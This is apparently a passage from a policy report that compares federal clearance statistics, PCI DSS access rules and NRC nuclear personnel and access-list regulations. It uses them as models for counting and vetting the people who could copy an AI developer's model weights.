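Some breakdowns remained unreliable in the combined data. One of the three databases didn't record whether a person was a government employee or a contractor, so the 2019 tables put 316,485 people, about 7 percent of the total, under "Other". Some databases also couldn't distinguish new clearances from renewals, so the 964,138 approvals that year include renewals as well as new clearances.

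It also did not standardize what agencies did before they sent in their data. For 2014, the NSA reported denying 9.2 percent of clearances and the FBI 0.1 percent. ODNI cautioned that such rates might not be comparable because agencies reported them differently (Federation of American Scientists, *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year*, 2015).

The best evidence on how well agencies count cleared people comes from GAO, which checked seven agencies' data for one quarter of 2024. Each agency reports its number of cleared people in two places on ODNI's form, and the two entries should match, but at five of the seven agencies they didn't. Of 28 statistics on the cleared population, 14 were inaccurate and 10 incomplete, and nine of the inaccurate ones were off by at least 50 percent. The seven agencies aren't a representative sample, but they are responsible for data on more than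 90 percent of people with clearances.

GAO's test was also fairly lenient. It compared ODNI's statistics with the agencies' own case records but could not verify those records, so an agency would have passed if its records and summary contained the same mistake.

An agency that submits the form acknowledges that its data are the most accurate available, but ODNI doesn't require it to verify this. Each agency is supposed to have a senior official responsible for the submission, but most of the seven couldn't identify theirs. GAO recommended that ODNI define that official's role, tell agencies how to assess their data, and check the results itself. *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) reports that GAO was still pressing ODNI in July 2026 to act on priority recommendations about personnel vetting.

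## How PCI DSS defines access by data and surrounding systems

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) starts with a piece of data, the card number, and then identifies the systems and people that could expose it. The federal counts of privileged users instead started with administrators and tried to list them. A rule on access to model weights could follow PCI DSS and start with the weights, since they are also data.

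The current version of the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* is 4.0.1, published in 2024 by the PCI Security Standards Council, whose members include the card brands. According to the Council's announcement, *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*, this version cleaned up the 2022 edition without adding or deleting requirements. *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* (2026), by the security firm Bright Defense, reports that the Council took comments on the text in June and July 2026, so it may change again.

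PCI DSS is meant for any organization that stores, processes or transmits card data, or could affect its security. That includes shops, banks, payment processors and many of their suppliers. The Council leaves enforcement to the card brands and to acquirers, the banks that handle card payments for merchants. They decide who must comply and who must prove it. No organization has quite the same authority over AI developers, so a similar rule for weights would need someone else to require proof of compliance.

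### A fixed definition of the data

Whether most PCI DSS rules apply depends on the primary account number, the long number on a card. Cardholder data means that number, alone or with the holder's name, the expiry date and a service code. Sensitive authentication data covers the printed security code, the PIN and the full contents of the magnetic stripe. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Glossary* defines the cardholder data environment as the systems, people and processes that handle either kind of data, plus any systems with unrestricted connections to those systems.

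PCI DSS doesn't let a shop decide that card numbers aren't sensitive, a choice that NIST's control on data repositories leaves to each organization. Two shops with the same records therefore start with the same data in scope.

Weights would be harder to define as firmly. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, compress it to cut running costs, and fine-tune it into other versions. A rule would have to specify which of these count. Partial copies are a particular problem because a weight file with a segment missing could still be most of a working model, whereas the Council treats a card number as unreadable once a company has removed a segment of it.

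### From the data to the systems around it

Scope means the people, systems and processes that the requirements apply to. The table shows how the Council defines scope and what the same approach would include for model weights.

| What is in scope | Payment example | Equivalent for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Systems, people and processes that handle the data | Payment terminals, card databases | The weight store, the training cluster, researchers who load the weights |
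| Systems with unrestricted connections to those systems | An office server on the same open network | A research server on the same network, even if it holds no copy |
| Systems, people and processes that could affect the data's security | Login servers, code repositories, badge readers | The login system, the training program's code, the data centre's door locks |

The last row would cover the two login administrators and four engineers who were missing from the hypothetical folder's permission list. The Council specifically lists authentication servers and the code repositories used to deploy software to the card environment.

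The Council limits "could affect," which might otherwise cover almost anything. A company can leave a system out of scope only if it isolates the system so well that an attacker who took it over still couldn't affect the security of the card data. A company doesn't have to divide its network, but if it doesn't, the whole network is in scope. An assessor must check any division that the company uses to reduce its scope.

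PCI DSS scope includes people who may have no way of reading a card number, such as those who maintain the badge readers that help protect the servers. A developer that used the same scope to count people with access to model weights would overstate the number, perhaps by a lot.

Encrypting card data generally doesn't take it out of PCI DSS scope for the company that holds the keys. A backup firm that stores only encrypted data and can't decrypt it may be able to leave that data out of its scope. A cloud provider that stored a developer's encrypted weights without the keys could similarly argue that its staff shouldn't be counted as having access to the weights. That argument would be much weaker if the provider's machines also ran the model, because that normally requires decrypting the weights.

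Every year the company must confirm its scope by identifying all the places where account data is held, including backup and recovery sites, and all the routes the data takes. It keeps a record of how it did this, and the assessor separately checks the result. The same step applied to model weights should find stray copies, such as one on a research server.

Many companies struggle to list their systems. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024), based on assessments by the company's security consultants, found that only 72.3 percent of organizations fully met the requirement to keep an inventory of in-scope systems in 2023, down from 82.9 percent a year earlier. An access list based on an incomplete inventory might omit people who can reach data on the unlisted systems.

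A smaller scope makes an assessment cheaper, so companies have an incentive to delete data they don't need, but also to draw the boundary too tightly. AudienceView, which hosts ticketing websites, doesn't store full card numbers, according to its *Attestation of Compliance for Report on Compliance* (2026). An AI developer can delete stray copies of its weights, but it has to keep at least one.

### Who counts as privileged

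The Council's glossary defines a privileged user as "any user account with greater than basic access privileges". Read literally, this treats each account as a user, so an administrator with two privileged accounts would count as two privileged users. The Council doesn't define "basic" and says the extent of privileges varies greatly between organizations.

The Council's guidance on administrators is more specific. *What is the intent of "administrative access" in PCI DSS?* gives examples that include accounts that can change permissions, alter encryption keys, edit executable files or directly query a database of card data. A researcher who can open the weight file has access similar to that of someone who can query the database, so the Council's approach could count the researcher as privileged, while NIST's definition might not. Engineers who can edit the training program would probably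 qualify under the Council's approach too.

The Council tells organizations to consider the damage a compromised account would cause, and by that test a researcher who can copy the whole model clearly belongs on the list. A developer could still object, because the Council also describes administrative work as going beyond what regular users do in routine business, and loading weights may be routine at an AI company. Each organization also identifies for itself which further roles need extra protection, so two developers could reach different answers unless somebody settled the point for both.

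### Requirement 7 applied to weights

Requirement 7 restricts access by "need to know", so people get only the data they need for their jobs. It also applies least privilege, as NIST does, to limit what they may do with that data. The PCI Security Standards Council distinguishes access to data from the privilege to read, change or delete it. This distinction matters less for weights, since read access is enough to copy the model.

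PCI DSS requires a company to assign access by job classification and function. An AI developer might let engineers who train the model read and change the weights, let researchers who study its internals only read them, and give the sales team no access. The standard doesn't limit how many people can hold a role, so a developer could give a "research staff" role to half the company. An assessor would then have to argue that those people didn't need the access.

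Authorized personnel must also approve each person's privileges. The assessor compares user IDs and their privileges with the documented approvals. This would reveal the fifth employee in the invented folder example, who got access through a project group without anyone having considered it.

#### The six-monthly review

Under Requirement 7.2.4, a company must review all user accounts and their privileges at least once every six months. It must check that each person's access still suits their job, address any that doesn't, and have management acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. The review became mandatory after March 31, 2025.

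Reviewing "all" accounts is more useful for counting than reviewing only privileged ones, because a company can't shorten the list by calling fewer people privileged. The review also covers vendor and other third-party accounts, and accounts used to reach outside cloud services. A developer following the same rule would have to review the accounts of contractors and outside testers as well as employees.

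The six-month interval isn't strictly mandatory, because PCI DSS allows a "customized approach", in which a company meets a requirement's stated objective by other means and the assessor designs tests to match. The objective for 7.2.4 requires only that management verify privileges "periodically". The alternative is supposed to be at least as secure as the original rule, but it needn't produce a list twice a year.

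For organizations that must meet the extra requirements for "designated entities", the review must also confirm that all access is authorized, and the customized approach isn't available, according to the text of requirement A3.4.1 reproduced on WithPCI's page. That version would suit weights better, because a researcher's access might fit the job even though nobody had approved it.

#### Software accounts

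Software accounts have separate rules. Requirement 7.2.5 limits them to the privileges the software needs to work, and 7.2.5.1 requires periodic reviews. The company sets the review frequency through its own risk analysis, much as it would fill in a blank in a NIST control.

In the invented folder, these rules would cover the training and backup accounts. If an AI agent operated the training account, the company would presumably review the agent's access on the same schedule it had chosen, while it would review a human researcher's access every six months.

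#### Direct queries

Requirement 7.2.6 is stricter and allows only the administrators responsible for a store of cardholder data to query it directly. Everyone else must use an application or another controlled method that allows only certain actions. The Council's reason is that misuse of query access has regularly caused data breaches.

Applied to model weights, this approach closely resembles RAND's proposal for reviewed functions. Only a few storage administrators could open the weight file itself, so the list of people with direct access would be short and meaningful. But the restriction would also hinder research tools that read the weights.

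The list would also depend on who can change the functions. PCI DSS requires companies to separate development from live systems so that only reviewed and approved changes go into use. Under that rule, an engineer couldn't alter the training program without someone else's approval. But a payment company can test a change for weeks before using it on real cards, while AI researchers may rewrite an experiment several times a day and run each version on the real model. An AI developer would have to slow that work down or accept that the people writing the experiments can reach the weights.

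### A short list of key holders

The standard comes closest to limiting how many people have access in its rules on encryption keys. Companies must restrict access to unencrypted key components, the pieces that form a key, to "the fewest number of custodians necessary". The Council says this will ideally be very few people, and assessors check the access lists. But the standard doesn't give a number, so companies with three or twelve custodians could both comply.

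Companies can also split a key so that no custodian can use it alone. In one scheme the Council mentions, any two of three pieces are enough to rebuild the key. A custodian who once held one piece shouldn't later receive another, because that person may still know the first. A developer that protected its weights this way could name three custodians, any two of whom could decrypt the file together but none of whom could do it alone.

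However, many people may be able to read the data even if few hold the encryption keys. The Council warns that disk encryption typically decrypts data automatically for any authorized user, so it gives no protection against an intruder with a valid account. The Council therefore no longer accepts disk encryption as the only protection for most stored card numbers. An AI developer with three key custodians might have hundreds of researchers whose accounts receive the decrypted weights, so counting only the custodians would badly understate how many people can take the model.

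### Where card numbers and weights part ways

Most payment work doesn't need the whole card number. Companies can mask some of the digits from employees who have no reason to see them all. AudienceView, for example, receives only the last four digits from in-person sales. Developers can test payment software with fake numbers, and the standard bans real ones from test systems unless those systems have the full set of protections.

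Researchers can find many software bugs using a small model, but those studying the leading model's behaviour may need to compute with its actual weights. A large part of an AI company's research staff could therefore qualify for access under "need to know", whereas a shop applying the same principle might show full card numbers to hardly anyone.

The large size of model weights helps the defender. A single card number is worth stealing and short enough to memorize. RAND's illustrative quota of 1 gigabyte a month would let out about 60 million sixteen-digit card numbers, but only a thousandth of a 1-terabyte model. A count of people with access to weights should therefore separate those who can compute with the model from those who can copy it out, a distinction that is unnecessary in PCI DSS.

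Stolen card data and stolen model weights also cause different harm. A thief can do more damage with more card records, but a bank can cancel a stolen number, while a developer has no similar remedy for a copied model. Leaving one person off a list of those who can read the weights could therefore matter more than leaving off someone who can look up a few cards.

### Outside assessors and self-assessment

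An organization can prove compliance in two main ways. A Qualified Security Assessor, from a company that the Council has approved, can examine it and write a Report on Compliance. Otherwise the organization may be able to complete a self-assessment questionnaire, such as the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 SAQ D for Merchants* (2024), which comes with its own attestation. The brands and acquirers decide what proof they'll accept.

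An outside assessment is much more useful than a self-assessment for counting people with access. Assessors examine records, watch staff at work and interview them, and must choose any samples without influence from the company. A self-assessing company could make an honest mistake about its scope and repeat it in every answer. One advantage of self-assessment is that the company can't use the customized approach, which is available only with a full report, to change the six-month interval.

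As with NIST's procedures, even a careful outside assessment may not establish the total number of accounts. The Council encourages assessors to test everything where software makes that practical, but it accepts sampling. An assessor who checks 30 accounts may not learn whether there are 300 or 340.

The evidence passes through several documents, and outsiders see the least detailed one.

| Document | What it would contain about account reviews | Who can normally see it |
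|---|---|---|
| Assessor's workpapers | Review records, interview notes, system data | The assessor and the company; the Council on request |
| Report on Compliance | A finding for each requirement, with references to the evidence | The company and whoever required the report |
| Self-assessment questionnaire | The company's own answers | The company and whoever required it |
| Attestation of Compliance | A summary result for requirement 7 | Also customers, and sometimes the public |

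The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Report on Compliance Template*, since replaced by a version for 4.0.1, describes a compliance report as effectively a summary of the assessor's workpapers. For each requirement, the assessor chooses one of four findings: in place, not applicable, not tested or not in place. The evidence must remain available for three years, but the assessed company may be the one that keeps it, according to a Council presentation, *Seismic Change or a Mere Ripple* (2022). Someone who later doubted a count of people with access might therefore have to rely on records held by the company that supplied the count.

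### How many organizations comply

Verizon's figures come from interim checks made several months before an organization's final annual assessment, so they show whether organizations keep their controls working during the year. In 2023, 87.3 percent of organizations fully met requirement 7, the second-best result among the twelve requirements. The worst result was 47.6 percent, for requirement 11, on security testing. An organization has to meet all twelve to comply fully, so at most 47.6 percent did.

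| Source | Share fully compliant |
|---|---|
| Verizon's data for 2015 | 48.4% |
| Verizon's data for 2016 | 55.4% |
| Verizon's data for 2017 | 52.5% |
| Verizon's 2020 report | 27.9% |
| Verizon's data for 2023 | At most 47.6% |

The first three figures come from Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*, and the fourth from Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020).

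These numbers describe organizations that Verizon assessed, which may differ from others. The recent sample also looks small, because all twelve of the 2023 percentages match whole numbers of organizations out of 63. When Verizon published the 2017 figure, it was adding about 400 assessment reports a year. Small changes between years therefore mean little. A company that failed an interim check may still have passed its final assessment, since it had time to fix the problem.

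The good result for requirement 7 doesn't show that companies carry out the six-monthly review well, because Verizon measured compliance with the previous version of the standard. The review didn't become mandatory until 2025.

### Does anyone outside see a count?

The mandatory review can produce a count inside the company, but PCI DSS doesn't require the company to calculate or publish it. The assessor must examine the review's documented results and so may well see a list of accounts. The result reaches customers as a finding on requirement 7 as a whole.

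An outside firm assessed AudienceView's ticketing service between February 4 and March 12, 2026. The resulting attestation names 18 outside providers, 14 of them payment processors, and lists one location in scope. The official form has a space for the number of locations but none for the number of people or accounts.

AudienceView also had to explain why some requirements didn't apply. It marked the rule on direct queries as not applicable because it had no access to stored card data. For another requirement, it said that vendors had no access to the payment card environment. One of the named providers supplies infrastructure support, presumably for other systems or without such access, but a customer can't tell which from the form. These explanations are more informative than a pass alone. An AI developer filling in a similar form would at least have to say which outside firms it relied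 on and why it thought a rule on weight access didn't apply.

Companies often already have the data they need for a count. Microsoft advises customers to meet requirement 7 with its identity system, Entra, which can list users' assigned roles and run regular access reviews, including for guests. A company could export the list on the day of its review and have the assessor check the total. This might make the report slightly longer, and the Council has already had to address complaints about its length, as it explains in *PCI SSC Releases ROC Template for PCI DSS v4.0.1*.

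## Nuclear material rules based on jobs that make theft possible

The US rules on nuclear material, like the payment-card standard, start with the thing worth stealing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses companies to hold nuclear material, has a personnel rule for sites that hold enough of the most dangerous kinds. Operators of those sites must identify every job whose holder could steal the material, and the NRC decides which jobs qualify.

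### Categories of material

The nuclear industry's "Category I" sites are named for a category of nuclear material, not a rank of staff or clearance. The categories come from *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), guidance for governments from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear agency. The table follows the copy in NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* and leaves out material that a reactor has made highly radioactive. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share.

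| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to at least 10% but under 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to under 10% | None | None | 10 kg or more |

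The US version of Category I is the "formula quantity", which also covers mixtures. eCFR's *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines it as 5,000 grams or more by this formula:

grams = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts only if the uranium is enriched to 20 percent or more. The multiplier of 2.5 makes 2 kilograms of plutonium equivalent to 5 kilograms of uranium-235, the same ratio as in the IAEA's table.

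Suppose a plant holds 900 grams of plutonium and 4 kilograms of uranium enriched to 75 percent, which contains 3,000 grams of uranium-235. The formula gives 3,000 + 2.5 × 900 = 5,250 grams, so the plant has a formula quantity. In the IAEA's table, each material on its own would only be in Category II.

If the plant shipped out 200 grams of plutonium, its total would fall to 4,750 grams and the personnel rule would no longer apply, although the same people would still work there with the same keys. If it instead held the 3,000 grams of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 19 percent, none of that would count and the total would be 2,250 grams. Moving material to a neighbouring site might not avoid the rule, because the NRC can treat neighbouring sites as one.

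The rule has a few exceptions, including research reactors and sites whose only material is so radioactive that a thief carrying it could become seriously ill within hours.

### Jobs that make theft possible

The personnel rule is section 11.11 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 10 CFR 11.11. According to eCFR's *§ 11.11 General requirements*, an operator must identify all jobs in which a person "could steal or divert special nuclear material" in any of three ways:

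1. working alone
2. cooperating with somebody who lacks the higher of two access authorizations, called NRC-U
3. directing or coercing anyone else to help

Special nuclear material means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The same test also covers sabotage that would expose the public to radiation, so the list may include people who could damage a plant but could not steal nuclear material from it.

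The rule names some jobs that always qualify:

- every position in the security force
- managers who can direct the guards, change security procedures, or direct routine movements of material or the routine status of vital equipment, meaning equipment whose failure could endanger the public
- jobs that require unescorted access to an on-site alarm station
- jobs that require unescorted access to the material or to areas with vital equipment

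These are examples, and any other job that meets the general test also belongs on the list. A footnote in NRC's *§ 11.11 General requirements* preserves a separate duty to have ways of observing people in the areas that contain the material, including those who are unescorted.

The list includes both guards, who may have no permission to touch the material but could let a thief in, and technicians, who handle it but may have no power over security. NIST's definition of a privileged user would more readily cover someone like the guard, who helps run the protections, than someone like the technician.

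Another NRC definition works more like a permission list. The physical protection rules define an "authorized individual" as someone the operator has designated in writing to watch over the material, control it, or have unescorted access to the areas that contain it. An operator could count those people from its own paperwork, but to comply with 11.11 it also has to work out which people without that designation could steal the material.

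These rules are still based on jobs, but people sometimes have access that their jobs don't explain. An analyst working only from job descriptions could miss the fifth employee in the invented folder, so a version for model weights would also need to consider people's actual permissions.

### Two levels of authorization

People in the listed jobs need an NRC-U authorization. Anyone else who needs unescorted access to a protected area (the fenced or walled part of the site) must have at least the lower level, NRC-R. The table combines the rules in eCFR's *Criteria and Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access* with the description of the background checks in NRC's *Final OMB Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 11*.

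| | NRC-U | NRC-R |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | People in jobs that make theft or sabotage possible, and people who move or escort the material | Others with unescorted access to a protected area |
| Background check | Records and interviews, generally covering ten years | Criminal, personnel, military and credit records |
| Normal renewal | Every five years | Every ten years |

Each application must name the person's job and justify the level of authorization by referring to the site's security plan. A renewal must include a statement that the job still requires that authorization. If an NRC-R holder takes on duties that need NRC-U, that person must apply again and describe the new duties. These records connect a named person to a job and a reason for access, which would make a count of people with access easier to check.

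The number of NRC-U holders still wouldn't exactly match the number of people with access. Someone with an NRC-R authorization can start a listed job while a complete application for NRC-U is pending. The operator may also give official visitors with a Top Secret clearance the same unescorted access as NRC-U holders. Similarly, an AI developer that counted only completed authorizations could leave out new staff and visiting government testers.

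### Who decides which jobs qualify

The operator proposes the list of jobs in its security plan, but the rule applies to any job "determined by the Commission to fall within the criterion". The operator must keep people without the right authorization out of those jobs starting 365 days after the NRC approves the plan. The NRC also decides whether to authorize each applicant.

If operators could decide for themselves who needed NRC-U, each job they left off the list would save them money and trouble. A new NRC-U application costs the full price of the government's investigation plus a processing fee of 90.2 percent of that price, though recognition of an equivalent existing clearance costs only $95.

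The NRC can reject the operator's choice itself, which an assessor checking NIST's AC-6(5) cannot do. It says it needs the job lists partly to make sure authorizations match job requirements. It can also seek a court order or civil penalty for violations, and willful violations can be crimes.

### Why requiring two people barely shortens the list

Companies often protect valuable things by making sure that nobody can take them alone. The second part of the nuclear test, the collusion clause, largely prevents a site from using such a safeguard to claim that nobody there "could steal" the material.

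Suppose none of ten technicians can take the material alone, but any two could take it together. Suppose also that none of them holds a job the rule names, since those jobs require NRC-U anyway. If two of the technicians, Ana and Ben, both lack NRC-U, each could steal the material with an accomplice who lacks it, so both their jobs qualify. The operator must then get at least one of them authorized. The same applies to every other pair, so at most one of the ten may lack NRC-U.

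Suppose Ben is the only one of the ten technicians without NRC-U. The other nine jobs still qualify under this clause, because any of those technicians could cooperate with Ben. Ben's job doesn't, because every possible partner has NRC-U. Requiring two people to act therefore reduces the list from ten jobs to nine.

The clause's reasoning is sound because, with nine of the ten technicians authorized, every pair includes at least one person who has passed the stricter check. If the operator authorized only five, the other five could form ten pairs in which neither person had passed it.

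If the theft required three of the ten technicians, the number of jobs that qualify would depend on how the NRC read the words "an individual". Read literally, the clause covers cooperation with only one other person, so none of the ten jobs would qualify under it. If the clause also covers several accomplices, at most two technicians could lack NRC-U, so the list would have eight people. A rule for model weights should specify whether it covers one accomplice or several.

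The third part of the test can put the last technician back on the list. It covers "directing or coercing any individual", including someone who already has NRC-U. If Ben supervised one of the others and could order that person to help, Ben's job would qualify too.

In the invented folder, requiring a second person to approve code changes reduced the number of people who could carry out a theft alone from eleven to seven. Those seven still count under the collusion clause. If each of the four engineers needs another of the four to approve a change, at least three of them count as well, which brings the list to ten. If an engineer could hide the theft in a change that a careless colleague approved, that engineer would be working alone, and the list would return to eleven.

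Both counts are useful. Seven people could each take the weights without help, and this count measures how well the approval rule works. Ten people need careful vetting because one corrupt colleague might be enough to make a theft possible. A developer that published only the first count could lower it quickly by adding approval steps, even if almost as many people as before were still worth bribing.

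### Two plants with one owner

The rule currently covers very few sites. NRC's *Fuel Fabrication* lists two licensed Category I fuel plants: Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, and a BWXT plant in Lynchburg, Virginia. BWXT owns both, and its *Highly Enriched Uranium (HEU)* describes them as the only Category I sites in the country NRC-licensed to handle highly enriched uranium. Ordinary power plants use low-enriched uranium and have separate rules on who may enter.

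The NRC once considered a wider programme. In an undated memo, NRC lawyers said its scope was difficult to decide because the competing considerations were "essentially intangible". Some staff doubted that anyone had shown a need for the programme at ordinary power reactors. The NRC had a clear idea of the material it was protecting, but still found it hard to decide how widely a personnel rule should apply.

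NRC's *Information Collection* (2023) also estimates that two organizations respond each year under Part 11, the part of the regulations that contains this rule. It expects 558 responses, which is not the number of people with access. According to the supporting statement, 556 are requests to recognize clearances that people already hold, an estimated 278 from each organization, and the other two are for record-keeping. New background checks fall under other paperwork. The NRC listed no plans to publish statistics from the collection, and the security plans that contain the job lists are protected information. Outsiders can therefore learn from these documents how many sites the rule covers, but not how many people have access.

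The number of sites may grow. BWXT plans to apply in early 2027 for a licence to produce enriched uranium next to the Erwin plant, including highly enriched uranium for navy reactors, according to ExecutiveBiz. The NRC has also proposed faster licensing for plutonium and fuel-reprocessing plants (Nuclear News, *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs*, 2026).

The rules may also change. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes replacing many detailed security requirements with broader performance goals. The main regulations it lists include Part 73, which defines the formula quantity, but not Part 11. The NRC later extended the comment period (NRC, *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). A Health Physics Society schedule (HPS, 2026) lists Part 11 among the regulations affected by a separate proposal on very small reactors.

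### The same test for model weights

A rule for AI could use the same two steps. A capability threshold would replace the quantity of material and determine which models the rule covers. For each covered model, the developer would then identify every job in which someone could copy the weights by acting alone, by working with a colleague who lacked the higher authorization, or by directing or coercing others.

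The regulator could name some jobs in advance, as the NRC does.

| Job in the nuclear rule | Possible equivalent for weights |
|---|---|
| Guards | Security staff who can open the server room or disable monitoring |
| Managers who can change security procedures | Managers who can grant exceptions to the access rules |
| Managers who direct movements of material | Staff who schedule transfers of weights between data centres |
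| Alarm-station staff | Analysts who watch for unusual downloads |
| People with unescorted access to the material | Researchers and administrators who can read the weights directly |

The engineers who edit the training program aren't in the table, but they would qualify under the general test. The list would therefore come close to a count of the people who have effective access.

The NRC's transport rule could also be useful. Before each shipment of a formula quantity, an operator must record the name and authorization number of everyone assigned to it and keep the record for three years. The NRC said in its supporting statement that it had no licensed Category I shippers, so this record was mostly theoretical. AI developers may often move weights between machines, and a similar record of each transfer would show an inspector where the copies went and who handled them.

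The threshold would be harder to transfer to AI models. A plant can weigh its plutonium, but a developer has to estimate a model's capabilities from tests, and better tools or further training may later bring out abilities that the tests missed. If each developer chose its own tests, the rule might cover one company but not another with an equally capable model. A regulator would have to specify both the tests and the passing score, and would probably have to revise them more often than the NRC revises its gram thresholds.

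### Copies, remote access and expert judgement

A careful inventory may reveal a theft of plutonium because less of it remains, but a developer whose weights have been stolen still has every file. An accurate list of possible thieves is therefore more important for weights, since the developer may never discover by checking its own files that the list left out a thief. The list can also go out of date whenever someone copies the weights, because each new location may give different people access.

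Remote access is a bigger problem for NRC-R, the lower authorization, than for the higher one, because NRC-R depends on knowing who is inside a protected area. Under the regulations, one acceptable barrier around that area is a fence at least eight feet high, including three or more strands of barbed wire on angled brackets. An employee who loads weights from home doesn't pass through any physical barrier of this kind. A regulator could draw a boundary around a network instead, but would then have to decide which connections cross it, as the payment-card standard does.

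NRC-U's test is whether somebody in the job could steal the material, so it doesn't depend on a fence in the same way. The NRC already requires operators to plan for cyber attacks and insiders as part of the theft threat. But distance still limits who can take uranium, since someone has to carry it out. With weights, possible thieves could include a cloud provider's staff on another continent. RAND's isolated room would bring back something like the fence, but researchers would have to work inside it.

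Deciding who "could steal" weights also takes expert judgement, and the answer can depend on how much time the thief has. Under RAND's example quota of 1 gigabyte a month, one researcher would need more than eight years to take out a 100-gigabyte compressed copy, and two working together would need just over four. An expert who considered thefts lasting up to five years would put both on the list under the collusion clause, while one who considered only thefts lasting up to one year would leave both off.

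The NRC reduces this kind of disagreement by naming some jobs, describing the attackers that operators must plan for, and making the final decision itself. That is practical with two plants, and it might also be for AI if the threshold were high enough to cover only a few developers.

Frequent changes in access are harder to handle. The original job lists were due in December 1985, and by 2023 the NRC expected no amendments to them in a typical year. An AI developer can create a new route to its weights in an afternoon by giving a program a new permission or starting a new research cluster. A regulator that approved every job in advance would either slow that work or approve lists that were already out of date. It could instead approve the test and the named jobs once, require the developer to update the list whenever access changed, and inspect without warning.

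## Approved access lists at nuclear power plants

The NRC's rule on access to power plants, 10 CFR 73.56, requires US nuclear power plants to keep lists of the people who may enter their most sensitive areas, and managers must reapprove them at least every 31 days. The fuel-plant rule in the previous section starts with jobs that make theft or sabotage possible. The power-plant rule also produces a list of names for each area, which is closer to what someone counting people with weight access would need.

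### Protected and vital areas

Vital areas lie inside a plant's fenced or walled protected area and contain equipment important for nuclear safety. People allowed to move around the protected area without an escort still need separate permission to enter the vital areas. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010) explains that the company running the plant grants this permission according to each person's duties.

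The power-plant rule mainly guards against sabotage that could release radiation, whereas the fuel-plant rule also guards against theft. A thief can copy weights without tampering with anything, so a developer that adopted the power-plant rule word for word might protect its models better against tampering than against copying.

### Who the rule covers

Under eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, four groups must go through a plant's access programme:

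1. people who will have unescorted access to protected or vital areas
2. people whose duties let them "take actions by electronic means, either on site or remotely" that could harm the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness
3. people who carry out the plant's defence, such as armed officers and alarm-station operators
4. the officials who review applications for access

The second group is the most relevant to weights, because its members may never enter the plant. An engineer who can change safety settings from an office in another state needs vetting, as does someone working beside the reactor. But the wording depends on a person's duties, so it could miss an employee whose account allows more than the job requires. It also covers harmful actions but not reading. A version for weights would have to cover anyone whose account can read, copy or move the weights.

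The Nuclear Energy Institute, the plants' trade association, uses a wider definition of an insider. Its *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014) includes anyone who can access an information system that connects, through another system, to a plant's operating systems. If an AI company's email and training cluster shared a login service, the same definition could include nearly all of the company's staff.

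The industry guide also separates authorization from access. People have "unescorted access authorization" once they have passed the checks. For "unescorted access" they also need plant training, a place in the random drug-testing programme and a physical means of getting in. A contractor can keep workers authorized between jobs, when no plant is letting them in. A count of authorized people is therefore normally higher than a count of people with access, as with security clearances.

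An outsider can't easily check which definitions the plants follow. The NRC endorses a 2009 revision of the guide that isn't public because it contains security information, according to NRC's *Access Authorization Program for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026). The 2014 revision is public but has placeholders for some dates.

### The 31-day list

The list for a vital area may include only people who have a continuing need to enter it for their work. A manager or supervisor who directs that work must approve the list, and the company must update it and have it re-approved at least every 31 days. In 2010 the NRC Office of the Inspector General described a slightly looser arrangement, in which the company updated the list every 31 days but had it re-approved only every quarter.

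A manager who directs an electrician's work should know whether the electrician still needs to enter a particular room, while a central security office might not. But the manager also has a reason to keep the electrician on the access list, since removing them could cause trouble the next time something breaks. A manager who approves the same forty names every month may also stop reading them.

Two companies with identical teams can have different counts if they renew their access lists at different intervals. Suppose 100 people need access to a weight store, and each month four of them move to other work and four new people replace them. The company adds the new people immediately but removes those who moved only when it renews the list.

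| Renewal interval | Names on the list just before renewal |
|---|---|
| One month | 104 |
| Six months | 124 |
| One year | 148 |

The 48 extra people on the yearly list still have access, so 148 would be an accurate count. But a reader comparing 148 with another company's 104 might wrongly conclude that the first company has a larger research team. The NRC avoids much of this problem by setting the maximum interval, whereas NIST leaves it to each organization.

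Some access also ends without a decision about whether the person still needs it, which removes names a busy manager might have left on the list. If a required background check is overdue, the company must withdraw the person's unescorted access until the check is complete. If someone spends more than 30 days in a row outside an approved access programme, the company must terminate that person's access.

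The vital-area lists omit escorted visitors and people who can enter only the rest of the protected area, and they don't apply during emergencies. An AI developer may similarly have emergency administrator accounts that bypass its usual restrictions. A count based on the developer's ordinary access list would miss anyone who could use only those accounts.

A separate rule requires certain plants to record the name, address and badge number of everyone authorized to have access to vital equipment, and the areas each person may enter, as the NRC explains in its 2026 proposal to change the security rules. An inspector could compare this record with the access lists and look for people who appear in only one of them.

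### Jobs with stricter checks

Most people with unescorted access need new criminal-record and credit checks every five years. Some jobs require them every three years, along with a new psychological assessment every five. This group, which the industry calls the critical group, includes:

- security managers and trainers who know the plant's defences in detail
- people who can grant others unescorted access
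- people who search for weapons, explosives and similar items
- people with "access, extensive knowledge, or administrative control" over the plant's digital systems, including network administrators
- armed guards, alarm-station operators and reactor operators

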